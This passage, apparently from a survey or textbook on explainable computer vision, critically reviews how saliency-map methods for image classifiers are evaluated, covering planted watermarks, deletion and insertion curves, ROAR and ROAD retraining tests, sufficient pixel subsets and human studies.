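The user can avoid the problem by also adding m to the baseline. If the old classifier is F, the new one computes F(z − m) for an input z. The gradients along the path from x′ + m to x + m are then the same as those along the old path from x′ to x, and the difference between image and baseline is also the same, so every score is unchanged. The test is a strong objection to using a zero baseline without checking what zero represents, but a weaker objection to Integrated Gradients itself. Gradient times input has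 no baseline to adjust, so its scores always depend on how pixel values are encoded.

### Blocks and boxes

Other experiments control which parts of a picture carry information about the class. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each picture consists of two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten digit that determines the class. The other, called the null block, contains a square with two diagonals and carries no information about the class.

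In two standard networks, the gradient was large in both blocks. The map therefore marked both the place where the digit was and the place where it would be in other pictures, which Shah and colleagues call *feature leakage*. They prove that leakage occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer, on a simplified version of the data. Adversarially trained networks, which learn from pictures with small changes designed to mislead them, had large gradients only on the digit.

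These results show that a large gradient doesn't mean a pixel is informative. The gradient may still correctly measure the pixel's influence on the output. A network that recognises digits in either position has to respond to strokes in both, so faint strokes added to the null block may well change its output. Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to small changes of this kind, which would explain their cleaner maps.

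Kim and colleagues designed artificial pictures in which the label follows a rule about the objects shown. A picture can contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The researchers trained networks on seven rules, using up to twelve combinations of objects, and checked on new pictures that each network followed its rule. Two rules depend on a single object, such as "yes if the large box is present". The other five are more complex. In one, the small box determines the label when the large box is present, and otherwise the letter does.

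A map counted as correct if more than half of its total score fell on the objects that determined the label. For the single-object rules, most methods passed on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. Even for these rules, the scores became less accurate as more irrelevant objects appeared. For the complex rules, LRP with the ε repair was the only method that passed on every combination of objects for any rule, and it did so only for the rule that requires both boxes. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods overall, marked almost every object under every rule, so a user could not have worked out from its maps which rule a network followed.

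The answer key for the complex rules is open to question. In a picture with a letter and only the large box, the label is "no" because the small box is missing, and according to the key, the large box should be highlighted. But the network can detect the small box's absence only from the empty background, which is marked as irrelevant in the key. The failures on single-object rules are harder to attribute to the answer key. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method scored far below the pass mark on its worst combination, even for these rules.

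*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) also uses busy backgrounds, placing circles, squares and triangles on scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Some shapes are very small, to challenge coarse maps like those from Grad-CAM. The paper treats any score on the background as an error, since the background does not predict the class. However, the classes include both filled and empty shapes, and the background visible inside an empty circle is what distinguishes it from a filled one. The answer key is therefore fair only if it counts those interior pixels as part of the shape.

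### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported the best-known success of saliency methods. LRP had highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures from one class, and they concluded that the classifier had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues point out that the watermark was also bright and full of sharp edges, and test whether these properties alone would have been enough to highlight it.

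Researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three training sets. In the class-tied set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a watermark, a translucent logo with some text. In the balanced set, half of each class did. The last set had no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each kind of data, using five random splits of the photographs and five random starting points.

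The table shows how well the networks distinguished cats from dogs, measured by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat, so guessing gives 50%.

| Training set | Tested with class-tied watermarks | Tested with balanced watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-tied | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Balanced | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
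| No watermarks | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The fall from 92.3% to 79.0% shows that the networks with class-tied training relied on the watermark. The networks with balanced training performed about equally well on all three test sets. If saliency maps reveal shortcuts, the watermark should stand out much more in the maps for the class-tied networks than in those for the balanced networks.

To test this, Clark and colleagues made two versions of each test photograph, one with the watermark and one without. They divided the average score of pixels in the watermark area by the average score of all pixels. The watermark covers 12% of the picture, so a ratio of 2 means it receives about 24% of the total score. The next table gives the average ratios for cats. *Gradient SHAP* estimates Shapley values from slopes at random points between a baseline and the image. Deconvolution is the backward rule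 of Zeiler and Fergus.

| Method | Class-tied training, clean picture | Class-tied training, watermarked picture | Balanced training, watermarked picture | Training without watermarks, watermarked picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.06 | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.11 | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.10 | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, ε repair | 1.17 | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
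| LRP, αβ-rule | 1.01 | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter (no network) | 1.07 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Pixel values (no network) | 0.97 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Adding the watermark to a test picture raised the ratio sharply for every method and every kind of training. The networks trained without watermarks could not have learned to use one as a shortcut, yet they gave it the highest scores. Across the three kinds of training, the presence of the watermark explained from 45% of the variation in the ratio (for deconvolution) to 67% (for LRP with the ε repair). The difference between class-tied and balanced training explained only 2% to 3%. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

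The 2% to 3% figure understates how much training affects the results for watermarked pictures. It comes from data that mix watermarked and clean pictures, so the large difference between the two counts as variation that training doesn't explain. For watermarked cats alone, the published means and standard errors imply that the difference between class-tied and balanced training explains roughly 11% of the variation for Integrated Gradients and 19% for LRP's αβ-rule. But a user normally has one network and no balanced version to compare it with, so a ratio of 1.89 on its own gives no more reason to suspect a shortcut than a ratio of 1.72.

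### Edges, brightness and inverted colours

The edge filter in the table subtracts four times a pixel's value from the sum of its four neighbours. The result is 0 in an area of constant brightness and large at a sharp edge. The filter uses no network, yet its ratio of 1.79 for watermarked cats is in the same range as those of LRP and Integrated Gradients, and its maps look like theirs. This similarity doesn't prove that the saliency methods detect edges, since the watermark can have the same share of the score in two maps for different reasons.

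To separate the effects of edges and brightness, Clark and colleagues inverted the colour code, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest, and trained new networks. The pictures were the same, the networks were about as accurate as before, and the absolute output of the edge filter did not change. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP with the ε repair, adding the watermark now lowered the ratio for all three kinds of training. With Integrated Gradients, it fell for class-tied and balanced training and did not visibly change for training without watermarks. With deconvolution and LRP's αβ-rule, the watermark still raised the ratio.

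Much of this reversal probably comes from the zero baseline, as in the test by Kindermans and colleagues. Suppose a watermark pixel has brightness 0.9, a fur pixel has brightness 0.3, and both have the same average slope. Integrated Gradients multiplies the slope by the difference from the baseline, so under the normal code the watermark pixel scores three times as much as the fur pixel. Under the inverted code their values are 0.1 and 0.7, and the fur pixel scores seven times as much. Changing the baseline from 0 to 1 along with the colour code would remove this effect. Deconvolution does not multiply by the pixel's value, which is consistent with its small ratios in the table and its lack of a reversal.

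In a companion experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures, using 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, stored as hue, lightness and saturation. In the class-tied version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these pictures scored 96.8% on similar data but only 64.3% when lightness was balanced across classes. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of training.

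Deconvolution, by contrast, gave lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures than in unaltered ones after class-tied training, but not after the other two kinds. A method that responds to what the network has learned should show this pattern. However, the test compares colour channels across the whole picture, so it provides little evidence about whether deconvolution would select the right pixels.

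### Gaps in the watermark study

Clark and colleagues tested five methods with default settings on one simple type of convolutional network. They left out Grad-CAM, RISE, occlusion and LIME, none of which multiplies a gradient by the pixel's value, so their results may not apply to those methods.

A demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) suggests that Grad-CAM may behave differently. It trains a network on pictures with a marker in a 5 × 5 pixel corner and checks whether the map's highest point falls inside that corner. On marked test pictures, the highest point fell there 96% of the time for the plain gradient and 100% for Grad-CAM. On clean test pictures, which have no bright marker to attract the score, the figures were 56% and 92%. A map that reflects what the network has learned could well point to the corner even in clean pictures, because the marker's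 absence is also informative. In the watermark study, by contrast, clean pictures had ratios close to 1 even after class-tied training.

Clark and colleagues took the absolute values of the scores and averaged them over the colour channels, which may have hidden a difference between the networks. If a network uses the watermark as evidence for "dog", the watermark's signed scores for that class should be mostly positive. In a network with balanced training, positive and negative scores might largely cancel. Taking absolute values makes scores of 0.4 and −0.4 identical. Sundararajan and Taly's objection to the early randomisation test therefore also applies here, although the published ratios don't show how much keeping the signs would have helped.

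The ratio is also an average, so it does not show how many of the top k pixels lie in the watermark. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a measure closer to top-k selection. It adds a patch to a varying share of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10 and reports how much of the top 10% of scores falls inside the patch. But its maps show how pixels in the training images influence a test prediction, so the results do not transfer directly to ordinary saliency maps.

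*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) keeps the test pictures the same and changes only the training. The task is to tell horses from zebras, and every test picture carries a watermark. As the share of watermarked training pictures rose from 25% to its maximum, the watermark's average LRP rank among twelve image segments moved from about 2.3 to about 1.5, and the accuracy gap between watermarked and clean pictures grew from 3.6% to 50%. Training can therefore affect the scores, but the watermark already ranked near the top when it made little difference to accuracy, so a user could hardly have told slight reliance from total reliance by its rank.

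### Informative pixels or pixels in use

Clark and colleagues judge the maps by whether the watermark is informative about the class, the standard that Haufe and colleagues defend. As with the wall in the moth example, a map that correctly shows what the network uses can be wrong by this standard, because a network with balanced training may need the watermark to recover the animal underneath.

The networks trained without watermarks are an even clearer case. Their AUROC fell from 89.8% on clean pictures to 87.1% with balanced watermarks and 84.7% when most of the watermarks were on dogs. The watermark therefore affected their outputs, and the pattern suggests that it tended to lower the "dog" score. Highlighting it was at least partly correct, even though it carried no information about the class in their training data.

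The maps are still not fully accurate when judged by how much the networks use the watermark. The AUROC of the networks with class-tied training varied by 13 percentage points depending on where the watermarks were, compared with 5 points for the networks trained without watermarks. Yet all five methods gave the watermark more importance in the networks trained without it. AUROC measures how well a network ranks pictures, so it is only a rough guide to how much the watermark changes each output. The difference in the class logit between the two versions of each photograph would be a better reference. Clark and colleagues had both versions but instead compared the maps with how the networks were trained.

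Someone looking for shortcuts needs to know whether the network uses a feature and whether that feature predicts the class in the training data. The AUROC table shows both for the watermark without a saliency map, but only because Clark and colleagues already knew which feature to test. In practice, people use saliency maps to find features worth testing. These results suggest that bright, sharp-edged features will often attract attention whether or not they are shortcuts, while a faint shortcut could easily be missed. Clark and colleagues therefore call for benchmarks in which the planted feature matches its surroundings in brightness and contrast.

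## Tests that remove the selected pixels or show only them

Ordinary photographs have no planted watermark to serve as a known answer. Researchers therefore remove the selected pixels to test whether they are necessary, or remove everything else to test whether they are sufficient, and run the classifier again.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues, who introduced RISE, proposed the two standard versions of this test. *Deletion* replaces pixels with baseline values, from highest score to lowest, and records the probability of the original class after each step. *Insertion* starts from the baseline image and restores pixels in the same order. The area under the probability curve summarises each result. A good ranking should give a small area for deletion, because the probability falls early, and a large area for insertion.

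Suppose a photograph of a dog has four equal parts, and a saliency method ranks them head, body, grass, sky. The table shows the probability of "dog" after each step.

| Parts removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Insertion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.325 under the deletion curve and 0.675 under the insertion curve. Reversing the ranking swaps the two areas, because restoring parts in one order produces the same pictures as removing them in the opposite order. A random ranking should therefore get about the same area in both tests if both use the same baseline.

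A ranking can do well on insertion but poorly on deletion. In the photograph of two ladybugs, a ranking that puts all of one ladybug first does very well on insertion, since one ladybug is enough for the label, but its deletion curve stays high until the second ladybug starts to disappear.

Both tests remain in common use. Zhang and colleagues measure faithfulness by the area under the insertion curve on all eight datasets. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, black out the top pixels in steps of 10%, from 10% to 90% of the image. They object that the usual curves follow only one class. A user may want to know why the label is "husky" rather than "shih-tzu", but removing fur could lower both probabilities. For such questions, they compute the area under the curve of the difference between the two probabilities.

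### Lost evidence or a damaged picture

A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data. If the class probability falls, the removed pixels may have been evidence for the class, or the black pixels themselves may have disrupted the classification.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because altered photographs are unlike those it was trained on. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the evidence, but the original network could not use it.

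A blurred patch or noise is also unusual, so changing the baseline does not remove the difficulty. Elisha and colleagues repeated their tests with blur, noise and other replacements and found consistent trends, which makes it less likely that black pixels alone produced their results. However, all the replacements could share a bias.

### Retraining on the altered pictures

Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). They compute a saliency map for every training and test image and replace the most salient 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. For each fraction, they train five new networks from scratch and measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The new networks have learned that the fill colour carries no information, so a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels were informative. A larger drop indicates a better saliency method.

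"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested 18 variants of saliency methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. This required 540 altered datasets, some of which kept the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. The paper also tested two pixel rankings that don't depend on the network, one random and one from the output of an edge filter.

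The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random selection on all three datasets and at every fraction of pixels removed. Networks trained without the pixels these methods ranked as most important were more accurate than networks trained without randomly chosen ones. The three methods also did no better than the edge filter. SmoothGrad did worse than random selection too, although it used 15 maps per image.

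Two other ways of combining noisy maps did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance across the maps. Part of the gain comes from ignoring the sign of the scores. Squaring a single map, which ranks pixels by absolute value, lifted the three basic methods slightly above random. Hooker and colleagues could not explain the rest of the gain, but they noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

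Keeping only the top pixels and retraining distinguished the methods much less clearly than removing those pixels did. A model retrained on a random tenth of the pixels already reaches 63.53% accuracy on ImageNet, so even a perfect selection could add only about 13 percentage points.

As in Cancela and colleagues' experiments, retraining also changes the question, and accuracy can hold up even when the removed pixels were the ones the original network used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a good selection in this way. Their own artificial example shows a further difference between the two questions. Each data point has 16 features,

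x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10,

and the label depends on whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four features contain the signal z. A ranking that puts the other twelve first is the worst possible one by this standard. Without retraining, accuracy nevertheless falls quickly as those twelve are removed. With retraining, it holds until 75% of the features are gone.

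Hooker and colleagues treat the early fall as an error of the test without retraining. But all 16 features also contain the much stronger noise η, and a least-squares model can use the twelve uninformative features to cancel it, as the classifier in the moth example uses the wall. Removing those twelve damages that model, while a new model trained without them can cancel the noise using the four informative features. Deletion without retraining is therefore closer to a test of which pixels influence the given classifier, while ROAR is closer to a test of which pixels are informative.

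### Class information in the mask

Retraining creates a new problem because the network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions such cues as a weakness of ROAR. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed that they can be strong.

Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good saliency map marks the object, which ROAR then replaces with grey. A retrained network can still get every picture right by finding the grey patch. Because accuracy doesn't fall, the map gets a low ROAR score even though it marked the right pixels.

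Rong and colleagues describe the effect with *mutual information*, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Write C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the altered picture. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The next term is the class information in the mask. The last term would offset the mask's contribution, but it is zero whenever the mask can be recovered from the altered picture. This is nearly always possible with a single fill colour. A small network distinguished replaced pixels from original ones almost without error.

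A ResNet-18 was trained to classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10 from the masks alone, with no pixel values, to measure how much the masks reveal. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from Integrated Gradients averaged as in SmoothGrad, compared with 85% for full images.

They correct this by filling the gaps less conspicuously. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct and diagonal neighbours both have the values 6, 6, 9 and 9, the pixel becomes 30/6 + 30/12 = 7.5. When missing pixels touch, their values depend on each other, so the program solves their equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the exact averages.

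When removed pixels were filled with the average colour, removing the top pixels first and removing the bottom pixels first gave unrelated rankings of eight saliency methods (rank correlation −0.01). The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61. With the average colour, the smoothed version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of four variants in one order and the best in the other. With the new filling, it was the best in both. Hooker and colleagues' poor result for SmoothGrad may therefore be partly due to masks that revealed the class, although the two studies used different datasets.

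The new filling also made retraining largely unnecessary. The rankings of methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the top pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the bottom pixels were, up from 0.15 and 0.09. Rong and colleagues call the version without retraining ROAD, for RemOve And Debias. It took 33 seconds to test one method, compared with 65 minutes with retraining.

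### An advantage for blocks

Tests that agree may still be wrong, because they may share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that affects both ROAR and ROAD. They removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same area from bird photographs, without using the classifier to choose the pixels. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks.

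| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Neighbouring pixels are so alike that removing scattered ones loses little information, whereas removing a rectangle can delete a whole head or wing. ROAR therefore scores the rectangle as a far better selection, although neither ranking uses any information about the network. Filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels can increase this advantage, because it restores scattered pixels almost perfectly but cannot rebuild the middle of a large block.

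Song and colleagues next smoothed ordinary saliency maps, either by blurring them or by replacing each score with the highest score nearby. Neither step uses the picture or the network, so by the *data processing inequality* neither can add information about the network to the map. Yet blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Across unprocessed maps, a measure of how abruptly the masks vary from pixel to pixel explained 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

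This could explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which removed whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Removing up to 70% of pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation did not reduce the retrained network's accuracy. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, which produce smooth maps, did much better, and smoothing the paper's own maps made them perform as well as those two.

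The theorem still allows blurring to improve a selection. Averaging can cancel noise in the scores, so a blurred map may well pick a more useful set of pixels even though it contains no more information. The results do show that a better ROAR score is not, by itself, evidence that a map reflects more of what the network does. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the masks alongside the scores.

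### Pixels that are enough for a network and not for a person

In their overinterpretation study, Carter and colleagues tested three kinds of network on only 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture, about 51 of 1,024. They selected these pixels with the downward search of Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS) and blacked out or greyed out the rest by setting their normalised values to zero. The networks had all been trained on full pictures, yet they kept almost all of their accuracy.

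| Network | Full pictures | Selected 5% | Random 5% | Selected 5%, new network trained on such pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% |

The networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full pictures. Four people who looked at 100 of these reduced pictures named the right class 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and roughly 94% for people shown full pictures. Their accuracy was higher when they saw 30% of the pixels, and higher still at 50%.

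On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network reached 90% confidence with, on average, only 9% of a photograph's pixels, and these often lay outside the object. For "pizza" they traced the plate and the table, and for "traffic light" they lay in the sky. Carter and colleagues use the term *overinterpretation* for cases where a classifier assigns a class with high confidence based on pixels that mean nothing to a person. They argue that these pixels reflect real statistical patterns in the datasets, because new networks trained only on such pixels classify new test pictures well.

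Rong and colleagues' objection applies to that argument. The search chooses pixels to support the label that the original network predicts, so their positions may reveal that label, and the retrained networks can learn to predict it from the positions. Training a network on the masks alone would show how much of the accuracy comes from the positions.

The high accuracy of the original networks is also less surprising because the search could choose from roughly 10⁸⁷ ways to keep 51 of 1,024 pixels, and it looked for one that kept the network confident. The search may exploit how a particular network reacts to masked pictures. Consistent with this, the pixels chosen for one ResNet18 worked poorly for others. A second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the reduced pictures correctly. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the search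 selected pixels for the network and not for a human viewer.

Even so, the experiment shows that a faithful selection can look like nonsense. A saliency method that always marks sensible objects would hide the network's reliance on such pixels. Set size was also informative, since misclassified pictures had smaller sets than correctly classified ones. This happened although the networks were less confident on the misclassified pictures, which would normally call for larger sets.

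Averaging the outputs of several networks made the sets larger, and so did deleting a random 20% of pixels from every picture, both in training and in use. For ResNet20, the deletion lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 92.5% to 91.0% but raised it on corrupted pictures, such as noisy or blurred ones, from 69.4% to 75.5%.

### Training a network to select its own sufficient set

If a network performs poorly on masked pictures because it wasn't trained on any, another remedy is to include them in its training. Bassan and colleagues do this in *sufficient subset training* (SST). Their network has one output for the class scores and another that gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. The selected pixels are those with a number of at least 0.5.

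During training, the program runs the network twice on each picture. After the first run it keeps the selected pixels, changes the others and runs the network again. It then adjusts the network to reduce

total loss = prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × size loss.

The prediction loss is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The faithfulness loss is high when the second run gives a different label from the first. The size loss adds up the pixel numbers, which favors a small set. Without it, the network could keep the faithfulness loss low by selecting the whole picture.

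The program changes the other pixels in one of three ways, each matching a form of sufficiency defined earlier. It sets them to a fixed baseline, draws them at random, or runs an attack that searches for small changes, of up to 0.12 per pixel value, that alter the label.

Bassan and colleagues compared SST with three methods that explain an already trained network: Anchors, SIS and the optimised masks of Fong and Vedaldi, which they call "gradient search". Anchors searches for a set of pixels that keeps the label with high probability when the other pixels vary. The next table gives results for handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its last three columns show how often the label stayed the same under each kind of change to the unselected pixels.

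| Method | Pixels kept | Attack (robust) | Random values | Black baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98% | 97.51% | 91.06% | 16.06% |
| SIS | 2.35% | 98.08% | 90.72% | 46.1% |
| Gradient search | 40.36% | 97.56% | 94.11% | 16.72% |
| SST trained with attacks | 1.42% | 99.28% | – | – |
| SST trained with random values | 0.65% | – | 99.11% | – |
| SST trained with the baseline | 23.69% | – | – | 96.52% |

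The same SIS sets passed 98.08% of the robust tests but only 46.1% of the baseline tests, so how well the method appears to perform depends heavily on which test is used.

The robust test is less strict than it sounds, because it allows only a narrow range of fillings. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.12 leaves the whole digit clearly visible, including the parts outside the set. A failed attack is also weaker evidence than a proof that no filling can change the label. Gradient search kept 17 times as many pixels as SIS and passed slightly fewer robust tests, which suggests that the choice of pixels hardly mattered. Running the attack with no pixels protected would show how much of the 98% comes from the network's ordinary resistance to small changes.

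The baseline test blacks out everything outside the set, which is a much larger change. SIS's guarantee that the set is sufficient holds only when the other pixels are filled in as they were during its search. Carter and colleagues' version fills them with the average value, so a mismatch with the black baseline may explain many of the failures.

SST needed about 186 pixels (23.69% of the image) to pass the baseline test, compared with 11 for training with attacks and 5 for training with random values. Five pixels are too few to show the shape of a digit. Since the same network selects the pixels and classifies the altered picture, training may have taught it to tolerate the random values or to encode the class in the positions of the pixels it keeps.

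On colour photographs, the results involve a clearer trade-off between size and faithfulness. These figures use the robust test.

| Method | CIFAR-10: pixels kept | CIFAR-10: label survives | ImageNet: pixels kept | ImageNet: label survives | Seconds per ImageNet photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 20.88% | 86.47% | 20.29% | 88.94% | 119 |
| SIS | 0.87% | 84.64% | 0.15% | 77.32% | 262 |
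| Gradient search | 60.7% | 92.41% | 78.97% | 90.92% | 267 |
| SST | 12.99% | 90.43% | 0.46% | 80.88% | about 0.0001 |

SST's clearest advantage is speed, because the network outputs the pixel set along with the label. It kept far fewer pixels than Anchors and gradient search on both datasets, but SIS found smaller sets than SST on both. Training with SST takes about twice the computation of standard training, or more with attacks, and it reduced accuracy by 2.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet. SST's faithfulness was measured on a network trained on altered pictures, while the other methods explained a standard network, so a better score does not necessarily mean a better selection.

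### Removal tests on tree bark and hand signs

Despite these objections, applied studies still use deletion and insertion without retraining to check saliency maps. Two studies from 2026, which share two authors, used them on small networks meant to run on phones. *BarkNet-Lite* (Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) identifies 20 tree species in Bangladesh from photographs of bark, and *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) recognises 38 hand signs. To check whether the network relied on the bark or the hand rather than the background, each study tested 200 pictures with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ (a variant that often gives more compact maps) and a random ranking.

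| Ranking | Bark: deletion | Bark: insertion | Signs: deletion | Signs: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.342 | 0.354 | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.306 | 0.454 | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.298 | 0.476 | 0.081 | 0.888 |

On bark images, Grad-CAM's deletion area is only 0.044 below the random one. Ali and colleagues call this margin modest and suggest that evidence for a species is spread over the whole trunk, so no small region is decisive. That is plausible, but a map that misses the important pixels would also produce a small margin, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations. The insertion margin is larger, at 0.122.

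When both tests fill the gaps in the same way, a random ranking should give nearly equal deletion and insertion areas, as it does on bark. On hand signs, the areas are 0.211 for deletion and 0.605 for insertion. Ahmed and Syfullah mention only a blurred baseline, but a difference this large suggests that the deletion test damaged the pictures more than the insertion test did. It is still fair in this respect to compare a method with the random ranking in the same column, but the absolute values mean little.

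A random ranking of single pixels is also a weak baseline for Grad-CAM, whose maps select connected regions. The shape of the removed area can matter a lot, at least with retraining, as Song and colleagues found with rectangles. Random regions of the same size and smoothness would be a better control. The margins on hand signs are large enough that Grad-CAM might well beat this control too, but it might not for deletion on bark.

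In both studies, the sharper maps were less faithful. On images of hand signs, Grad-CAM++ highlighted a tight area around the fingers, while Grad-CAM covered the whole hand and some of its surroundings. Ahmed and Syfullah multiplied each image by its map, which darkened the low-scoring areas. The probability of the predicted sign fell by an average of 97% with Grad-CAM++ and 54% with Grad-CAM. They conclude that the network also uses the context that the compact maps leave out.

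This last comparison partly depends on the area each map covers, because a compact map darkens more of the picture. Deletion and insertion avoid this problem because they use only the order of the pixels. However, if a map gives nearly the same low score to every pixel outside a small peak, the order of those pixels is almost arbitrary, and a broader map can do better by ranking the pixels around the peak. Either way, the Grad-CAM++ map is the worse guide to these networks, even though it looks more precise.

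### Whether highlighted regions help people

All the tests described so far measure a classifier's response. People look at a highlighted region to decide whether to accept the label or to predict what the classifier will do next, and experiments with people directly test whether the region helps them do this.

In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to accept or reject labels for ImageNet photographs and pictures of dog breeds. Saliency maps helped no more than showing similar pictures from the training data. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people who saw the maps did worse working with the classifier than the classifier did alone. Automatic scores for the maps correlated poorly with how much the maps helped people.

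Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether saliency maps help people predict a classifier's output. The 1,150 participants studied examples of the classifier's decisions, with or without the maps, and then predicted its output for new pictures. The maps helped when the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, and when it identified leaves by features that non-experts would not know. They did not help participants predict its mistakes on similar ImageNet classes.

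The difference between these cases fits what a saliency map shows, which is where the important pixels are. That is enough to reveal that a classifier uses the snow behind a wolf. But when two classes depend on the same part of an animal, the map marks that part for both and doesn't show which detail decided the label. The maps for Ahmed and Syfullah's network had the same limitation. For five misclassified hand signs, the maps for the correct and the predicted sign both marked the same hand.

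## Whether the selection stays the same across small changes and across methods

Two photographs of the same leaf, taken a second apart, differ slightly in almost every pixel value. If the classifier gives both the same label but the selected pixels lie on the stem in one and at the tip in the other, a user has little reason to trust either selection. The same is true when two saliency methods select different pixels from a single photograph.

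### Counting shared pixels

Researchers usually make both comparisons with *top-k intersection*. If S and T are the sets of the k highest-scoring pixels in two maps, it is the share of pixels they have in common:

top-k intersection = |S ∩ T| / k

Suppose k is 4 and the first map selects a two-by-two block of pixels in columns 3 and 4. The second map selects the same block shifted one column to the right, in columns 4 and 5. Both sets contain the two pixels in column 4, so the intersection is 2/4 = 0.5. If the block shifts by two columns, the intersection is 0, the same as for a block in the opposite corner.

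The overlap expected by chance depends on k, the number of pixels selected. Two random selections of half the pixels share about 50% of their pixels, while two random selections of 1,000 pixels from a 227 × 227 photograph share about 2%.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) used this measure on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. They changed each photograph so slightly that a viewer would not notice and the label stayed the same, then compared the top 1,000 pixels before and after. Random changes of 8 brightness levels brought the average intersection below 0.3 for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that scores changes from a reference image. Changes chosen to disturb the map lowered the intersection much further. In a picture of a trailer truck, such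 changes moved the focus of the map to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

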